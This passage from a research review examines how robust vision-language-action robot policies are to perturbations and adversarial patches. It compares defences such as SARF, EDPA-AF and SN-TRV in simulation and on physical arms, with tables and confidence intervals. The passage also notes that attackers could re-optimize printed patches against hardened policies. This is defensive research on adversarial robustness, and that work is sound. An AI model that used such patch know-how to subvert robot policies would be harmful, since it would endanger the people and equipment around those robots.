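In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven features of LIBERO's tasks. They also used the benchmark's automatic generator to make more than 20,000 training demonstrations and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. This training used random variation, without a worst-case search.

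| Changed feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The overall gain of 11.6 points did not carry over to a different benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests policies on eight tasks with 22 kinds of change made before an episode and 20 made during it. The fine-tuned policy averaged 59.2% with changes made before the episode and 63.8% with changes made during it, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the original. Even the large improvement with moved cameras did not appear in one camera test, where both versions scored 0% on Goal. The most likely explanation is that the training data and the LIBERO-Plus tests came from the same generator,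 so the policy learned that generator's changes.

Robustness seems to carry over better to new tasks than to new kinds of change. In another experiment, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With changed cameras, success reached only 20.8%.

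The choice of policy can matter more than this kind of hardening. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 completed 84.45% of LIBERO-Plus tasks after ordinary LIBERO training, more than OpenVLA-OFT completed after training on the benchmark's own perturbations.

There seem to be no published LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus results for EDPA-AF, SARF or Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA. The position tests are especially important for EDPA-AF, because its encoder could learn to fill in a bowl hidden by a patch based on where the bowl usually stands. That would raise the success rate under attack on the standard suites but make the policy worse at finding a bowl that had moved.

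### Depending on one camera

Hardening could also make a policy rely less on one of its cameras. If the perturbations in training affect only the main camera, the policy can reduce its loss by relying more on the wrist camera. It would then resist patches in the main view without having learned to recognize anything behind or around them. Testing the policy with each camera blacked out in turn, before and after hardening, would reveal this, but published tests of the adversarially trained policies do not seem to include that comparison.

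A policy can depend much more on one camera than another. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images as well as actions, on the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved main camera. The policy completed two-thirds of them with the main camera removed, but almost none without the wrist camera. A policy may therefore score high on robustness to camera position only because it relies on a camera that wasn't moved. This could explain part of OpenVLA-OFT's 92.8% after fine-tuning. To prevent this reliance, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view during training and testing.

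Training on random changes of appearance doesn't remove a policy's dependence on the wrist camera. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), hiding that camera lowered the success of policies trained this way by an average of 56.2 points. The drop was about the same whether training had changed both camera views in the same way or independently.

*MaskVLA* (2026) proposes hiding the main camera's image at random during training so that the policy makes better use of the wrist view. This can work only if the wrist view contains enough information to choose the action. At the start of an episode, the target may be outside that view, and the policy can then match the demonstration only by remembering where the object usually is. That guess tends to succeed in LIBERO because the layouts are nearly fixed, so a policy trained this way should also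 be tested on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects.

High success can be a warning when a test removes information the robot should need. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covered the target object in the camera images to varying degrees and at different stages of the task, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 91.3% of the time. Its success rate fell to 16.2% when the test hid the gripper or the points of contact, and to 29.3% when one camera's view was missing or replaced.

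## Trials on physical robots

A simulator pastes an adversarial patch straight into the image, but in a real workspace the printer, lighting and camera all alter the pattern before the policy receives it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with camera images of printed copies and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. Most pixels in a real scene also changed from one frame to the next.

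Changes in lighting can weaken an attack. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a patch against an object detector, both printed on paper and pasted digitally into images. The digital patch worked about equally well at every brightness, but the printed one stopped working once strong light overexposed the picture. Under coloured light, the detector's accuracy score (out of 1) was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 when the researchers imitated the same lighting digitally, so the digital test overstated the attack's effect.

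As a robot's wrist camera approaches an object, a patch beside the object appears to grow and tilt, and may blur. The arm's mistakes also have physical consequences, which simulators model only roughly. In trials by Guo and colleagues, undefended policies sometimes knocked a bowl over, and shadows could make the arm descend straight towards the table.

### SARF against a printed patch

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (SARF) reports trials on a PiPER, a tabletop arm with a two-fingered gripper. The researchers printed AGSD patches between 5 and 20 centimetres wide and varied the objects' starting positions and the camera's viewpoint and distance. The table shows the paper's reported success over 100 trials per task and condition.

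| Task | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, patch | EDPA-AF, patch | SARF, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| Open a drawer | 71% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack | 66% | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| Average | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% |

SARF did much better than EDPA-AF on every task. The published averages combine the patch sizes, so it is unclear whether SARF protects against the largest patches as well as the smallest. In simulation, patch size greatly affected undefended policies.

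### Transferred defences on the same type of arm

Zhang and colleagues tested π0 on a PiPER arm with two cameras and printed EDPA patches. For each of four tasks, they used SN-TRV to combine the weight changes from hardening the model on two other tasks, and they also tested each change alone. They ran 100 trials per task and condition.

| Task | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, patch | One update, patch | SN-TRV, patch | EDPA-AF, patch |
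|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack cubes | 64% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

On the arm, SN-TRV gave 90% of EDPA-AF's improvement, coming close to direct hardening as it had in simulation. A single update gave only about a quarter of EDPA-AF's improvement. This is more surprising, because in simulation the Spatial update alone gave π0 90% of EDPA-AF's improvement on Goal and 77% on Long.

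The two updates each add about 7 points alone but 25.5 points when SN-TRV combines them, even though it applies each at less than full strength. Perhaps neither update alone changes the encoder enough to handle images from a real camera. Nobody has tested that explanation, and π0 showed no comparable jump in simulation.

### Ordinary faults on the FR5 arm

Guo and colleagues tested their RobustVLA on a Fairino FR5 arm with an external camera and a wrist camera. The four tasks were picking up a blue bowl, picking up a bowl when the colours varied, putting bread on a plate and placing a cup next to a plate. They fine-tuned the policies on 25 demonstrations per task, half as many as LIBERO provides.

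The researchers then disturbed the robot in four ways. They added a neon light and irrelevant objects, altered the motor calibration and interfered with the control signal, gave spoken instructions containing dialect or irrelevant remarks, and added camera noise. This noise was the same software noise used in the simulations, so that part of the test was only partly physical. They left out external forces, which could have damaged the arm. They ran ten trials of each task for each kind of disturbance.

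Across the four tasks, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's. On the blue-bowl task, Guo and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More demonstrations helped π0 considerably, so part of RobustVLA's advantage at 25 demonstrations comes from making better use of scarce data. But π0 gained only five percentage points (two trials out of 40) between 50 and 100 demonstrations, and it remained 30 points behind RobustVLA. The remaining gap is good evidence that the method helps with faults like those used in training. No disturbance in these trials was optimized against the policy, so they provide no evidence about resistance to an attacker.

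### Which differences are larger than chance

With 100 trials, chance can easily move a success rate by several points. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses for its own robot trials:

$$\frac{2k+z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{z^2+4k\,(1-k/n)}}{2\,(n+z^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of successes, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. SARF succeeded in 74 of 100 pick-and-place trials under attack, which gives an interval from 64.6% to 81.6%, centered on 73.1%.

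EDPA-AF's interval on the same task is 41.3% to 60.6%, well below SARF's. The undefended policy's interval without a patch is 70.0% to 85.8%, which largely overlaps SARF's. The trials therefore establish that SARF beat EDPA-AF on this task, but not that SARF with the patch did worse than the undefended policy without it.

Averaging over tasks narrows the margins:

| Comparison of averages | Difference | 95% margin |
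|---|---|---|
| SARF over EDPA-AF, both with the patch | 24.3 points | ±7.6 |
| Undefended without a patch over SARF with one | 7.0 points | ±7.3 |
| SN-TRV over the undefended policy, both with the patch | 25.5 points | ±6.2 |
| EDPA-AF over SN-TRV, both with the patch | 2.8 points | ±6.9 |

The FR5 results have fewer trials but much larger differences. With 25 demonstrations, 37 successes in 40 trials give a confidence interval of 80% to 97%, while π0's 15 successes in 40 give 24% to 53%. Results for one task under one kind of disturbance are far less certain. According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 points when the success rate is near 50%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

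All these margins assume independent trials, but according to the same survey, robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. The margins also do not include variation between training runs.

### Simulated and physical gains

For the patch defences, one way to compare the two settings is by the share of the patch-induced drop in success that each defence recovered. A defence that restores success to the undefended policy's clean level scores 100%. The simulated figures for π0 are averages over the Goal and Long suites.

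| Defence, policy and attack | Simulated success under attack | Share recovered | Success under attack on the arm | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF, OpenVLA, AGSD | 0% → 71.4% | 93% | 23.0% → 65.0% | 86% |
| EDPA-AF, OpenVLA, AGSD | 0% → 3.4% | 4% | 23.0% → 40.7% | 36% |
| EDPA-AF, π0, EDPA | 41.2% → 81.0% | 86% | 20.3% → 48.5% | 59% |
| SN-TRV, π0, EDPA | 41.2% → 80.6% | 85% | 20.3% → 45.8% | 53% |

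SARF's simulation result carried over well to the physical robot, although the simulated attack was re-optimized against SARF and the printed one was not. EDPA-AF did far better against the printed AGSD patch than against the digital one. Printing and changes of viewpoint probably weakened the pattern, so the patch worked partly as an obstruction or distraction, and EDPA-AF handles ordinary obstructions well.

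π0 shows the opposite change. EDPA patches left it with 47% of its clean success in simulation but only 30% on the arm, and both defences recovered less there. The printed patch may have filled more of the cameras' views, or π0 may have been less secure in tasks it learned from real recordings. *Phantom Menace* also found π0 much more fragile on a real arm than in simulation, under quite different attacks.

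RobustVLA's gain was much larger on the arm than in simulation, where it averaged 14 points. The physical disturbances weren't matched in strength to the simulated ones, and the arm trials omitted external forces, against which the method had helped little in simulation. π0 probably also had more room to improve on the arm because there were few demonstrations.

### Gaps in the physical evidence

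Both PiPER tables report clean success only for the undefended policy, so they don't show whether hardening reduces it. If hardening with SARF lowered clean success from 72% to 66%, it would raise average success only when more than one run in eight was attacked. A large loss on a real arm is possible, since broad colour augmentation lowered SmolVLA's score by 30 points on a task that required distinguishing a red ball from a blue one. Guo and colleagues report 100% clean success for every method, but a policy can score perfectly on an easy task despite a moderate loss. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 83%.

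Both PiPER tables also lack a success rate for a random printed patch. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) found that adding any object of similar size accounted for much of the apparent success of such attacks on an object detector. Some of the drop from 72% to 23% could have the same cause.

Neither PiPER study reports testing a printed patch that had been re-optimized against the hardened policy. In simulation, re-optimization roughly halved the hardened OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long. An attacker with a similar arm could go further by using the camera's pictures of each printed version to improve the patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* recommends optimizing patches in the physical world for this reason.

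Yin and Zhang, two of the SARF researchers, ran the closest thing to a replication. They tested VLAGuard in 2,000 trials on a PiPER, adding cube sorting and pouring to the earlier tasks and dimming the light by 30% in some trials. Under attack, average success was 23.0% without a defence, 40.6% with EDPA-AF and 67.4% with VLAGuard. But four of the task results are identical to those in the SARF paper, including all three stacking results that the studies share. Some trials may appear in both papers, so an outside group still needs to repeat the experiment. Physical tests of other types of defence are much smaller. With the consistency check, for example, 16 of 20 trials succeeded, which gives a confidence interval of 58% to 92% for the success rate.

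None of these trials measured safety around people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that a safety claim should state the intended users, the task, the environment and the kinds of contact allowed. The risk depends on how severe an injury could be as well as how likely it is, and success rates don't record severity. *RedVLA* (2026) describes simulated failures in which the arm kept pressing against a drawer or tabletop with more than 100 newtons of force.

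A policy can complete a task and still act unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated LIBERO episodes for excessive contact force, disturbed objects, tilted loads and similar problems. Fifteen policies with success rates above 90% had at least one of these problems in 18% to 28% of episodes. The scenes contained no people, and the limits are approximations rather than certified safety thresholds. Still, future trials of hardened policies could record contact forces and displaced objects alongside success. In one of the paper's experiments, further training on safety labels raised π0.5's share of safe episodes on LIBERO's Spatial tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.
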